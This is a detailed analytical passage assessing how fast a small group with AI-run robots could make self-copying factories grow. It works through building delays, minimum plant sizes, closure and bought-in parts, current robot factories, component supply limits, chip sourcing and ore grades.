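Davidson and Hadshar suggest that fast-breeding machines could switch from copying themselves to building more complex machines, either by instinct or on instructions from AI. Nobody has built such a machine. The comparison with animals therefore shows that some future technology might double in weeks. It does not show when that technology would arrive, and it is no reason to expect steel mills and robot arms to double that fast.

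To check whether learning could reach such speeds, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how many robots the Earth could power. At 100 watts each, 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could run 100 trillion robots, a billion times as many as humanity had built. Growth on that scale would cut the doubling time from a year to a few hours with their middle learning curve, and to less than a second with their fastest. No machine could copy itself in under a second, so the curve must flatten before then, and the calculation cannot show where. A thousandfold expansion is a far smaller extrapolation, but it still relies on costs falling at the same rate through ten doublings.

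### Why building time takes over

If the number of factories doubles every two months, it grows eightfold in six months. If each factory also takes six months to build, the group must always have seven under construction for every one in operation. The full cost of each of the seven is spent over those six months, so the working factory must produce 14 times its own value every year. That is about ten times the figure in Binder's most extreme case, which is 1.38. Cheaper robots would not make up the difference, since even free labour barely raises Binder's growth rate.

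The same reasoning works for any factory. If it makes k times its own value in new capacity each year, takes B years to build, and absorbs its cost evenly over that time, the growth rate is

g = ln(1 + kB)/B

For a six-month build, B is 0.5:

| New capacity per year, as a multiple of the factory's own value | Doubling time if building took no time | Doubling time with a six-month build |
|---|---|---|
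| 0.85 | 10 months | 12 months |
| 1.38 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 2.3 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 1.1 months |

Near today's productivity, building time adds about two months to the doubling time. At a hundred times today's productivity, it accounts for almost the whole doubling time, and a further tenfold improvement would save less than two weeks. Building time also slows growth in the learning-curve example. If the first doubling still takes 12 months but factories always take six months to build, the ten doublings take about 62 months instead of 52. The last one takes nearly three months, about twice as long as in the original example.

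Building time can fall too. Binder's faster estimates assume round-the-clock robot crews, prefabricated parts and no delays for permits or administration. But concrete still has to harden and furnace linings have to cure, which sets a minimum building time. A batch of advanced chips spends about 90 days in the factory, which Binder assumes AI could cut to 30.

In its early years, a small group could avoid some of the wait for buildings by moving into empty warehouses. In Binder's original model, cutting that wait from six months to nothing raises the growth rate from 0.66 to 0.75, which shortens the doubling time by about a month and a half. The advantage lasts only while suitable buildings are available.

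Buying equipment could take the group much longer than that. Binder counts three months for a large power transformer, the time it takes to make one, but buyers wait years because manufacturers have long queues of orders. Leaving out the queue makes sense for a whole economy that can build more transformer factories. A group that needs a transformer for its next factory has to wait its turn, pay another buyer for a place in the queue, or learn to make transformers itself.

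### Signs of a bad estimate

It is easy to confuse payback time with doubling time, even with good industrial data. By Binder's figures, the equipment in America's machine-tool industry could produce enough to replace itself in about a month, and the equipment in a steel mill could do so in less than three weeks. The economy containing both still needs at least seven months to double, not counting construction delays.

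A claimed doubling time much shorter than the time needed to build a factory is a sign that the estimate leaves out lags. Dividing the building time by the doubling time gives the number of doublings during construction. If the result is three, as in the example above, the factories must be about ten times as productive as in Binder's best case. If it is six, there must be 63 factories under construction for every one in operation. An estimate that gives no building time is probably treating it as zero.

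Some estimates also rely on technology that nobody has developed yet. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes solar power systems that could reproduce in weeks, but that design assumes decades of engineering advances. Miniature machine shops and atom-scale machines need development as well. Development time belongs in the total. If a group spends three years developing a machine that then doubles every two months, its first ten doublings take 56 months, or an average of 5.6 months each. It would still finish before a group that doubled once a year from the start. But if development took nine years, the group that started immediately with ordinary machines would finish its ten doublings first.

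## Finding the smallest factory that could copy itself

The one-year doubling time applies to an economy that already has every industry in the right proportions. Binder's tables also treat industries as divisible, so an economy that needs 1% more steel adds 1% more steelworks. This works for the United States, which has many steelworks, but a small group starts with none and cannot buy a thousandth of one. It has to find the smallest set of machines that can make every machine in the set, or keep buying whatever its own machines cannot make. Engineers have published several designs for such a set, but nobody has built one.

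### Why some plants do not shrink

A plant's minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which it can make its product at close to the lowest possible cost per unit. For a machine shop, that may be a few lathes and milling machines. For a steelworks it is far larger, mainly because of heat. A furnace holds heat in its volume and loses it through its surface. If every inside dimension shrinks tenfold, the volume falls a thousandfold but the surface only a hundredfold. Even with walls of the same thickness, each kilogram of molten steel then loses heat ten times as fast.

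Chemical plants follow similar geometry. A tank twice as wide and twice as tall holds eight times as much but has only four times the wall area, so small plants need more metal per kilogram of product. Some processes also have a minimum practical size. The lunar factory in NASA's 1980 study would have extracted elements from soil by acid leaching, and Freitas estimated that a leaching plant stops scaling normally below about 1,000 kg. The design used two plants of 1,250 kg each, so the engineers could not have shrunk the factory much without redesigning it.

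Chip factories are large because the machines that print circuits have to be just as accurate, and the air and chemicals just as clean, whether the plant makes ten chips a day or a million. A group that wants only a few hundred chips still needs nearly every kind of machine a large manufacturer has.

Suppose a group's robots and machine tools weigh 100 tonnes and can make 100 tonnes of equipment a year, and the smallest workable steel mill weighs 400 tonnes. The group could copy its machines in one year, but copying the machines and the mill would take five. If the first mill can supply 50 times as much steel as the original machines use, though, the machines can double five times before the group needs a second. At full use, the mill adds only 8% to the weight of the machines it serves. A large minimum size therefore makes starting much harder but has less effect on later growth.

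Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, covered 1,100 acres and was one of the most self-contained factories ever built. According to Freitas and Merkle, ships brought ore and limestone from Ford's own mines and quarries, and the plant made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines. It could make nearly every part of a car. But building a second River Rouge would also have required blast furnaces, presses and 100 miles of internal railway, which a car plant cannot necessarily make.

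### Four designs

Four published designs differ in size and in how much they depend on outside help. The NASA team whose work Freitas and Gilbreath edited wanted a lunar factory that made everything it contained. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) begins with a smaller set of lunar machines that cannot copy itself and improves it over six generations. The factory in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) relies on human operators and complex machinery from Earth. Carl Feynman's Autofac, from *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, is a miniature machine shop in a metal box one metre on each side.

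| Design | Seed mass | Closure | Time to copy or double | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1980 | 100 tonnes | 100% of materials and parts, as a goal | 1 year, assumed | Possibly instructions from Earth |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes at first, 12 to 41 tonnes in all | Partial, then 100% by the sixth generation | 2 years per generation | Electronics, then only chips, then nothing |
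| Shubov | Not given | Almost all parts; no figure | Under 1 year, as a target | Complex machinery, computers, operators |
| Autofac | 50 kg | Shapes its own metal parts but makes no materials | 5 weeks | Steel, lubricant, electronics, power |

The lightest seed, the 50 kg Autofac, makes none of its own materials. Nobody has designed a seed that combines that mass with the NASA factory's 100% closure.

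NASA's figures of 100 tonnes and one year were assumptions that the engineers chose first and then checked for plausibility. Freitas explained that 100 tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon, and a compromise among earlier estimates of 15 to 433 tonnes. Estimates of the power the seed would need ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Freitas called the numbers crude and wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and later designs have not settled the question.

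The 100 tonnes included a chip-making plant that, according to Freitas and Merkle, would weigh 7 tonnes and draw about 20 kilowatts. Chips were far simpler in 1980, so these figures are a poor guide to what a factory run by modern AI would need. Other parts of the design now look too heavy. The NASA team allowed 4.4 tonnes for mining robots, but Metzger and colleagues, using data from machines NASA had since tested, estimated that their smaller set would need only 0.35 tonnes of excavators.

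Metzger and colleagues would first send the Moon five excavators, three humanoid robots, eight 3D printers, a metal refinery, two chemical plants, a machine for making solar cells and a two-tonne power station. These can make only poor alloys, so the second generation of equipment weighs 2.5 times as much for the same work. Quality then recovers, and the share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in the third generation to 100% in the sixth. The industry ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment if the machines run at half speed and 40,000 tonnes if they run at full speed.

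These results depend heavily on how fast the printers work. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) repeats the calculation for the first set. At the assumed 0.5 kg an hour per printer, the set makes 24.5 tonnes a year, more than three times its own weight. At 0.1 kg an hour, it makes 4.9 tonnes. Metzger and colleagues put the commercial printers of their day at 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour. At that speed, a generation might take ten years instead of two. They suggest printing moulds and casting the parts, which should be much faster. A group on Earth could do this from the start because it can buy foundry equipment.

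Shubov gives no seed mass, but he expects several million tonnes of machinery after 10 to 12 doublings, which implies that exponential growth starts at roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tonnes. That growth follows a set-up stage of about ten years, and the number of operators grows almost as fast as the factory. In 2021 he suspected that a fully autonomous version might need technology centuries away. Progress in AI has since weakened that judgement about control, but it has done less to simplify the machinery.

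Some designs have a smaller seed because the figure includes only what a rocket must deliver. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes landing a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it starts copying itself. Freitas and Merkle cite another lunar plan in which 5 to 10 tonnes of robots, moulds, mirrors and solar panels grow into a factory covering about a square kilometre. In both cases, the smallest factory that can copy itself is much larger than the delivery.

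### Shrinking a machine shop

The Autofac design best fits the idea of a small group starting with very little. Feynman first observes that a machine shop can make any part of itself, given steel, a machinist and enough time. From the prices of machine tools, he estimates that one machinist would need about a year to build a second shop. His full-size shop weighs 6,250 kg and fills 125 cubic metres. Shrinking every dimension to a fifth divides the volume and weight by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, which gives one cubic metre and 50 kg.

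Shrinking the shop also makes it faster relative to its size. If a cutting tool moves at the same speed but has only a fifth as far to go, each job takes a fifth of the time. (The small shop removes 1/25 as much metal per hour, but it has only 1/125 as much to remove.) Feynman then divides by four because a robot does not need to rest, and multiplies by two because it is clumsier than a person:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

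A full-size shop run by robots would take half a year to copy itself. After two years, one full-size shop would have become 16, together weighing 100 tonnes, while one Autofac would have become about a million, together weighing more than 50,000 tonnes.

The scaling argument is sound for machining, but the five-week figure covers only machining. Each copy starts with 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, and most of the AI runs in a data centre elsewhere. By weight, 92% of the input is steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else. Like the month Binder calculated for American machine tools, the five-week figure leaves out the time suppliers would need to expand.

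One commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* objected that most of the effort goes into the imported 2%, because electronics are harder to make than steel parts. Another pointed out that even 1980s-quality chips need a couple of dozen exotic, very pure chemicals. Feynman agrees that these parts are worth far more per kilogram than steel, and plans to import them in "starter packs" of about a kilogram. He plans to reach a billion Autofacs in about three years, which would take about a million tonnes of starter packs.

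Heat is a more basic problem. Feynman concedes that ovens and electric motors scale badly, though he expects this to matter little inside the box. Steelmaking, however, cannot fit in the box. He guesses that a furnace should melt at least a cubic metre of steel at a time, enough for 100 Autofacs, and that five melts a day would supply 15,000. By these figures, a group making its own steel could run its mill once a month to supply 5 tonnes of Autofacs, or continuously to supply 750 tonnes. Either way, it would also need the mill, a power supply and ore, so a 50 kg seed is enough only while somebody else makes the steel.

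Precision is harder to judge. If a bearing in the full-size shop needs a gap of 0.02 mm, the miniature version needs 0.004 mm. One commenter asked whether errors would build up from copy to copy. Feynman replied that toolmakers had learned by 1840 how to make accurate tools with less accurate ones, and that a robot could do the same by grinding surfaces against each other with abrasive powder. History supports his claim that this is possible, but he does not say how much time the grinding would add to the five weeks.

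The five weeks also depend on specialised factories that the Autofac does not contain. Feynman worked out the machinist's year from the prices of machine tools, and those prices are low partly because specialised plants make the components. For example, an electric motor's core is a stack of thin steel plates, which factories stamp out of rolled sheet. A shop that had to mill each plate would take far longer and waste a lot of metal. Feynman includes equipment for winding motors and making ball bearings, but admits he may have forgotten other machines that save a lot of labour.

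A commenter doubted the plan for a different reason. At a firm where they had worked, which spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining, people still had to change cutting tools once or twice a shift and sometimes clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. Feynman hopes AI below human level could run the Autofac, but according to another comment, the plan is infeasible unless the AI is near or above human level. The small-group claim already assumes AI that capable, so this objection matters less here than the ones about steel and chips.

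A recent design for Mars suggests how much a list of production machines can leave out. *Mars Seed* (2026) describes a complete system that would use living organisms to turn Martian air, ice and soil into habitats. The biological equipment makes up only about 15% of the landed mass and uses less than 10% of the power. Most of the rest supports the organisms, notably a nuclear power supply for converting carbon from the air into a form they can use. A machine shop would have a different ratio, but it would also need a supply of power and refined materials.

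### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Full closure requires a factory to make all its own parts. It must also make all the tools for making them, as Ellery points out in *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016). Each tool has parts of its own, some of which need further tools. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and the tools for making each kind add r new kinds on average. The full list then has 1,000/(1 − r) kinds. If r is 0.5 the list ends at 2,000, and if r is 0.9 it ends at 10,000. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas used this reasoning to show that a finite self-copying factory is possible. American industry as a whole proves that the list can end, but it is no evidence that a 100-tonne factory could make everything on its list.

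Designers can shorten the list by using the same few screws, alloys and motors everywhere. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that the need for closure favours simple designs over sophisticated ones. Simpler machines are usually heavier or slower, like the second generation on the Moon, which weighs 2.5 times as much as the first.

A factory that can make every kind of part must also make enough of each one on time. If each copy needs 20,000 ball bearings and the factory's only bearing machine makes 10,000 a year, a copy takes two years however fast everything else runs.

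Raw materials become harder in the same way. Freitas calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. For a single element this is

R = O/(E × I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the plant recovers. If a machine is 1% copper, the soil is 0.01% copper and the plant recovers 93% of it, the factory needs about 108 kg of soil per kilogram of machine. The same soil can yield other elements too, so the element with the highest R sets the total.

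| Mix of elements in the product | Soil needed per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|
| The NASA design, with 18 elements | 45 kg |
| Average resource use excluding fuel, with 28 elements | 1,631 kg |
| American industry, with 84 elements | 2,984 kg |

For all three mixes, 2 to 14 kg of soil was enough for about 90% closure. With the American mix, going from 90% to full closure therefore requires at least 200 times as much digging. The NASA team dealt with this by designing the factory to work without the rare elements. Ores on Earth are much richer than lunar soil, but no single site has all of them, so the digging would rise just as steeply for a factory on Earth if it used only materials from its own site.

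Measuring closure by mass hides most of this difficulty. Freitas and Merkle compare several tonnes of chip-making equipment with the few ounces of chips inside it, a ratio of about 35,000 to 1. If a 100-tonne factory had the same proportion of chips, it would contain less than 3 kg of them. If it made everything else itself, it would have 99.997% closure by mass but still could not produce a working copy without a delivery of chips. Chips are light enough to store, however. Ten doublings would need about 3 tonnes, which a group could in principle buy in advance, though it would have to order about a thousand times as many chips as its first factory contains.

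### How much a growing factory has to buy

Early studies of manufacturing in space put achievable closure at 90 to 96% by mass, and engineers call the missing 4 to 10% "vitamin parts". If a seed of mass M has closure c and doubles n times, the total mass of bought-in parts is

(1 − c) × M × (2ⁿ − 1)

A 100-tonne seed that doubles ten times grows to 102,400 tonnes, an increase of 102,300. At 96% closure, suppliers have to provide 4% of the added mass, or about 4,090 tonnes.

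| Closure by mass | Bought in over ten doublings | Bought in for the tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,230 tonnes | 5,120 tonnes |
| 96% | 4,092 tonnes | 2,048 tonnes |
| 99% | 1,023 tonnes | 512 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 102 tonnes | 51 tonnes |

These totals leave out spare parts for machines that wear out. The group makes half of its purchases during the last doubling, so a purchasing plan that works for the first few years may not work for the last. Metzger and colleagues found the same pattern for industry on the Moon. If lunar factories never became able to make chips, the mass of chips launched from Earth would grow exponentially, and within a few decades launching them would cost too much.

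A limit on supplies turns exponential growth into linear growth. Suppose the factory with 96% closure doubles every year, but its suppliers will sell it no more than 200 tonnes of parts a year. It can then add at most 5,000 tonnes of machinery a year. The limit doesn't slow it for the first six years, when it grows to 6,400 tonnes. Growing from there to 102,400 tonnes takes another 19 years, compared with four if supplies were unlimited.

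### A large seed or lasting suppliers

An assessor has to decide whether the group intends its factory to have full closure or to keep buying parts. Full closure requires a larger seed, and the extra plants slow copying. Suppose the plants for the last 4% weigh another 100 tonnes and add nothing to the group's output of other machinery. The seed then weighs 200 tonnes and doubles every two years instead of every year. It needs 18 years to reach 102,400 tonnes, while the factory that buys its vitamin parts needs ten.

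A heavier seed is not necessarily a handicap. Space engineers want a light one because rockets are expensive, but a group on Earth can use container ships. In the discussion of the Autofac, one commenter recommended a seed a thousand times larger, made up of specialised plants, and argued persuasively that there is less reason to keep the design simple if AI can do the engineering. Starting with a seed 100 times as large also saves more than six doublings. But such a seed is a small industrial district, which is much harder to set up unnoticed than a single box.

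Partial closure is the more realistic start for a small group. The group could begin with machining and assembly, add a foundry and a steel mill once it was large enough to use them fully, and leave chips until last. Metzger and colleagues propose a similar sequence for the Moon. Purchases would shrink as a share of each copy, but their total tonnage might still grow. If closure rises from 90% to 99% over ten doublings, the first copy of a 100-tonne factory needs 10 tonnes from outside, while the tenth doubling adds 512 copies and needs 512 tonnes.

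To tell which kind of factory an estimate assumes, the assessor needs the closure percentage, the weight of the largest plant that the group cannot shrink, and the name of each bought-in part, along with the number of companies that make it.

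## Judging how much of itself a robot factory can make

Robots have helped to build robots since at least 1981, and in 2026 several companies opened new factories to do this. These factories are the best evidence of how close current technology comes to closure. None makes its robots from raw materials, and most still need people for some of the assembly.

### Fanuc's unstaffed nights

In January 1981 the Japanese company Fanuc opened a $38 million plant near Mount Fuji where robots and computer-controlled machine tools made parts for more robots. According to *Fanuc Ltd*, an encyclopedia entry, it ran with 100 staff instead of the 500 it would otherwise have needed. The staff maintained the robots and assembled the parts into finished products, so robots did the machining but not the assembly. Cooper reported in *Brother Robot*, a May 1981 newspaper article, that the staff were there only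 eight hours a day. For the other 16, the machines ran by themselves while one employee watched on video.

Cooper also reported that the plant used 30 robots and made 350 a month. At that rate, it took two and a half days to make as many robots as it used, but it did not supply the machine tools, building and staff that a second plant would need.

Freitas and Merkle recount that Fanuc hoped to raise the plant's yearly output from $70 million to $300 million within five years while increasing its staff only from 100 to 200. Even with that saving in labour, a factory that kept to the same pattern would need about 2,700 people after its output had doubled ten times.

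Freitas and Merkle also repeat a claim that the plant failed economically and that Fanuc eventually shut it down, then tried again in 1998. If so, the closure came late or was only partial, because Fortune's *JAPAN'S ROBOT KING WINS AGAIN* (1987) described Fanuc's robots working through the night. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) reports that the company also had robots assembling motors in a new factory by 1983. In the 1998 plant, a two-armed robot with a vision sensor and six force sensors assembled smaller robots from finished parts. Today, by Fanuc's own account, its machining shops run without people for long hours, including nights and weekends, while workers and robot arms together assemble some of its machines.

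Machining was easier to automate than assembly because a clamp holds the metal in a known position and the tool follows a programmed path. An assembly robot has to find each part, correct small errors in the part's position and handle floppy things such as cables. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle wrote that workers still routed bundles of wires largely by hand.

### The new robot factories

The Chinese company UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. Its Cruzr robots unstack, load and carry materials alongside human operators, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists robot arms, driverless carts, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators as the equipment for final assembly. People probably still do some of the assembly, because a power-assist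 manipulator usually takes the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it.

UBTECH says the line makes one robot every ten minutes and can make 10,000 a year. At that speed, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift on 208 days, so the two figures agree only if the plant keeps roughly ordinary working hours. The estimates of a one-year doubling time instead assume that plants run almost around the clock. If this line ran every hour of the year, it would make more than 52,000 robots.

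Neither figure is a record of output. Gasgoo reports that UBTECH sold 921 full-size robots in the first half of 2026, before the plant opened, and earned 590 million yuan from them. That is about 640,000 yuan (roughly $90,000) each, three times what Binder assumes a mass-produced robot would cost. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports in its comment *UBTech* that the company said in January that its Walker S2 humanoid was at most half as efficient as a human worker. A robot that works at half a person's pace for three times the hours does the work of 1.5 people, whereas Davidson and Hadshar assume it does the work of six.

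UBTECH also depends on outside suppliers. MERICS mentions components from the American chipmaker Texas Instruments. Robots In Life, a blog and so a weaker source, reports that UBTECH's Shenzhen factory buys the components for its actuators, the motor and gearbox units that move each joint, then does the final assembly and calibration itself.

In the same month, the Chinese carmaker XPENG launched a line for its IRON humanoid and said it had automated more than 80% of the line's core processes (Xinhua, *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end*, 2026). This percentage does not show how much labour remains, because if machines do 80 steps out of 100 but the other 20 take half the working hours, people still do half the work. By November the chairman was describing the assembly line as fully automated (Gasgoo, *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027,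 Official Debut Slated for Q2*, 2026). Even so, XPENG plans to use its first robots mainly as shop and tour guides, not to build more robots, and nearly 10,000 people from the car division support the robot's development. Mass production is due to start in January 2027. The line's full speed of one robot every two and a half minutes is still a target (Faisal, *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor*, 2026).

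*Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that robots assemble other robots at the Agile Robots factory in Munich, but people still assemble the hands and do the final assembly. The company aims to ship thousands of units this year.

Tesla has the largest gap between target and output. In October Elon Musk said the company had installed most of a line in Fremont, California, that could make a million Optimus humanoids a year, though he expected it to take a year or longer to reach that rate (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that Tesla was making several hundred a week in August. If that means 300 to 500, the annual rate was 16,000 to 26,000, or about 2% of what Musk says the line can make. Tesla uses most of these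 robots for testing, training and collecting data. Their hands are fragile, and suppliers have struggled to keep up quality at higher volumes. In December Musk said large-scale production would start around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

Even if robots did every job at UBTECH's plant, a second line would still need worktables, test equipment and parts-making machines from elsewhere.

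### Which parts would run out first

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière do not trust that trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Production of ordinary robot arms is about 570,000 a year and takes roughly eight years to double.

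They then calculated how many humanoids the world's existing suppliers could support if every suitable part went into them. Precision reducers set the lowest limit. These are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast but weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. It also needs four cycloidal reducers, and the world makes 2 million of those a year, enough for the same number of humanoids.

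If a group starts with 1,000 such humanoids and doubles the number every year, the fifth doubling adds 16,000 robots, as many as the world made in 2025, and the tenth adds 512,000. The table compares what the group would need with current world output.

| Component | Humanoids a year that world output could supply | Share needed for the fifth doubling | Share needed for the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
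| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 3% | 102% |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 | 2% | 51% |
| Torque sensors or precise position sensors | 1,250,000 | 1% | 41% |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 1% | 34% |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 0.4% | 11% |

A group with money could probably buy its parts for the first five doublings. By the eighth, it would need a quarter of the world's planetary reducers, and few suppliers could deliver that many on top of their existing orders. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and they think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. But in a surge, the group would compete with every other robot maker for the extra supply.

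### What a simpler robot would give up

The largest saving comes from building fixed arms instead of humanoids. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid, and a design with very dexterous hands, such as the current Optimus, could need three times as many as their basic model. An arm bolted to the floor has six or seven joints, and a two-finger gripper may need only one motor. The company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers because its software makes up for the limits of the hardware. But a fixed arm can't move to the next job or pick up most tools made for human hands, so the group would have to redesign its factory around the arms.

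A good machine shop could learn to make reducers, which require tolerances of micrometres but not clean rooms. The factory could also use simpler gearboxes with lower ratios. If a joint needs 60 newton-metres of torque, its motor has to supply 0.6 through a 100:1 reducer or 10 through a 6:1 gearbox. The simpler gearbox therefore needs a much larger motor, which wastes more electricity as heat whenever the robot holds a load still. MIT's Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot weighing 9 kg, uses 6:1 gears and can do a backflip. The Berkeley Humanoid Lite, another small robot, uses 3D-printed plastic cycloidal gearboxes. Plastic gears bend and wear more than steel ones, so they are a poor choice for lifting castings.

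Most robot motors contain neodymium magnets, which depend on a few refiners of rare-earth elements. An induction motor needs only steel and copper or aluminium, and the first Tesla Model S used one. Ferrite magnets, made mostly from iron oxide, are another substitute, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their volume. Both options usually make a motor heavier for the same torque. In an arm the extra weight compounds, because the shoulder has to carry the motors further along. If each added kilogram needs 0.4 kg more motor and frame to support it, and that needs 0.4 times its own weight in turn, and so on, the total is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 kg. Low-ratio gears also need larger motors, so a group would probably have to choose between using them and giving up rare earths.

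Ball bearings need hard steel balls that are round to within a fraction of a micrometre. A lathe can make a plain bronze sleeve instead, but the sleeve has much more friction and a looser fit. If a shaft has 0.05 mm of play in a sleeve 50 mm long, the end of a one-metre arm can move by 1 mm, which is too much for precise assembly. The world makes tens of billions of bearings a year, so a group would do better to buy them for as long as it could.

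Battery factories need purified lithium salts, coated metal foils and very dry air. Lead-acid batteries are much easier to make but store about 35 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with roughly 200 for lithium. Switching to lead-acid would raise the weight of a robot's 2 kilowatt-hour battery from 10 kg to 57 kg, nearly as much as the entire IRON robot, which weighs 62 kg. A fixed arm can run from a cable and loses no time to charging. IRON needs 20 minutes of charging for every 90 minutes of work, so keeping 100 robots working around the clock would take 122 of them.

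Some sensors are easy to leave out. With low-ratio gears, motor current gives a fair estimate of the force at the joint, so the robot may not need a torque sensor. The estimate is worse with a 100:1 reducer, where friction hides the smaller forces. Wire coils can replace optical position sensors, usually with some loss of precision. Cameras are harder to replace because their image sensors are chips.

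### Whether to make chips or store them

Mature-node chips are made with older processes that have larger features and need less advanced equipment. They are good enough to read sensors and drive motors. In 1974, the Swedish company ASEA built a robot arm that ran on one of the first 8-bit microprocessors.

The AI needs far more computing than such chips can provide. XPENG's IRON carries three AI chips and can navigate without a network connection, a design the company calls "strong edge, weak cloud". A group could instead put simple chips in the robots and do the heavy computing in a data centre. UBTECH already splits the work between a "super brain" for decisions and "mini-brains" for real-time actions, according to Global Times' *In a first, humanoid robots work as team in Chinese auto factory*.

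Distance limits how much of a robot's computing can be done elsewhere. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through fibre to a data centre 1,000 km away and back, before any computing. A walking robot may adjust its motors a thousand times a second, so it would make about ten adjustments before a reply arrived. The computing that controls balance and grip therefore has to stay on the robot, while planning can happen elsewhere. A broken connection would stop every robot that depends on it.

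Old chip processes still need very pure materials. Silicon for chips contains less than about one foreign atom per billion, and a production line also needs ultrapure water, special gases and light-sensitive coatings. Its equipment includes furnaces, vacuum chambers, machines that fire ions into the silicon, and projectors that print the circuit pattern. In 2021 the hobbyist Sam Zeloof made a chip in a garage, but he started from ready-made silicon wafers, and his chip had 100 transistors, compared with 2,300 in Intel's first microprocessor from 1971.

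Dust is a further problem. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. For a chip 5 mm on each side, A is 0.25. A clean line with 0.5 defects per square centimetre gets 88% working chips, while a dirty one with 10 gets only 8%. Larger chips do much worse. At 1 square centimetre, the dirty line would get about one working chip in 22,000.

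For the first doublings, buying and storing chips is almost certainly cheaper than making them. Suppose each robot needs $300 of control chips weighing 50 grams. A group that starts with 1,000 robots adds 31,000 in its first five doublings. Those robots need $9.3 million of chips, weighing about a tonne and a half. All ten doublings would take $307 million of chips. Bosch spent about €1 billion on the mature-node plant it opened in Dresden in 2021, and that plant buys its silicon and chemicals from other firms. On cost alone, a group might never need its own chip line, but it would need one if suppliers stopped selling. A stockpile also makes it harder to change the robots' design, because a robot with a different control board may not be able to use the stored chips.

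By Binder's figures, each robot would need about $13,000 worth of data-centre servers, more than 40 times the cost of its control chips. The first five doublings would require buying about $400 million worth of servers, since a mature-node line could not make the advanced chips inside them.

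## Adding the time to open mines and refineries

A group that learns to make its own motors and gearboxes still needs copper and steel. Whether metal would hold the group back depends on how much ore there is and how soon it can be mined and refined. The Earth has enough ore for the world economy to double at least a couple of times, but a new mine takes about 16 years to open on average.

### How much poorer ore slows growth

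Binder argues that minerals alone would not prevent an industrial explosion, because mining is only about 1% of output and even large increases in its cost do little to slow growth. Copper is the hardest case among bulk industrial metals. Miners took the richest deposits first, and the average grade (the share of the ore that is copper) has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. At 0.5%, miners have to dig and crush at least 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper. Halving the grade would double that amount and require about twice as many trucks and crushers. Smelting costs would stay the same, because mills first concentrate any ore to about 30% copper.

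Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would take roughly as much again. Binder estimates how far grades would fall as the economy grew:

| Size of the economy | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining equipment per tonne, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| Twice | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.35 times |
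| Five times | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 times |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

Iron matters more because machinery is mostly steel, and the increase for iron is at most 1.4 times even in an economy ten times as large. For all the metals together, Binder estimates that the growth rate of 0.79 a year falls by about 0.02, which lengthens the doubling time by about a week.

The last row of the table is doubtful. With today's methods, an economy ten times as large would need another 7.2 billion tonnes of copper. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, lists 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper in known deposits and estimates that undiscovered deposits hold another 3.5 billion. Growth on that scale therefore needs a substitute, and aluminium, which makes up roughly 8% of the Earth's crust, is a good one. An aluminium cable with 1.6 times the cross-section of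 a copper one carries the same current at half the weight, and motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large.

Mining costs are also rising faster than falling ore grades alone would explain. *Acid test*, a news article on the International Energy Agency's 2026 minerals outlook, reports that the capital cost per unit of capacity added at existing copper mines has risen 65% since 2020. Binder's figures imply that costs would rise only 35% if the entire economy doubled. But mining is such a small part of output that even an error this large would barely change the growth rate.

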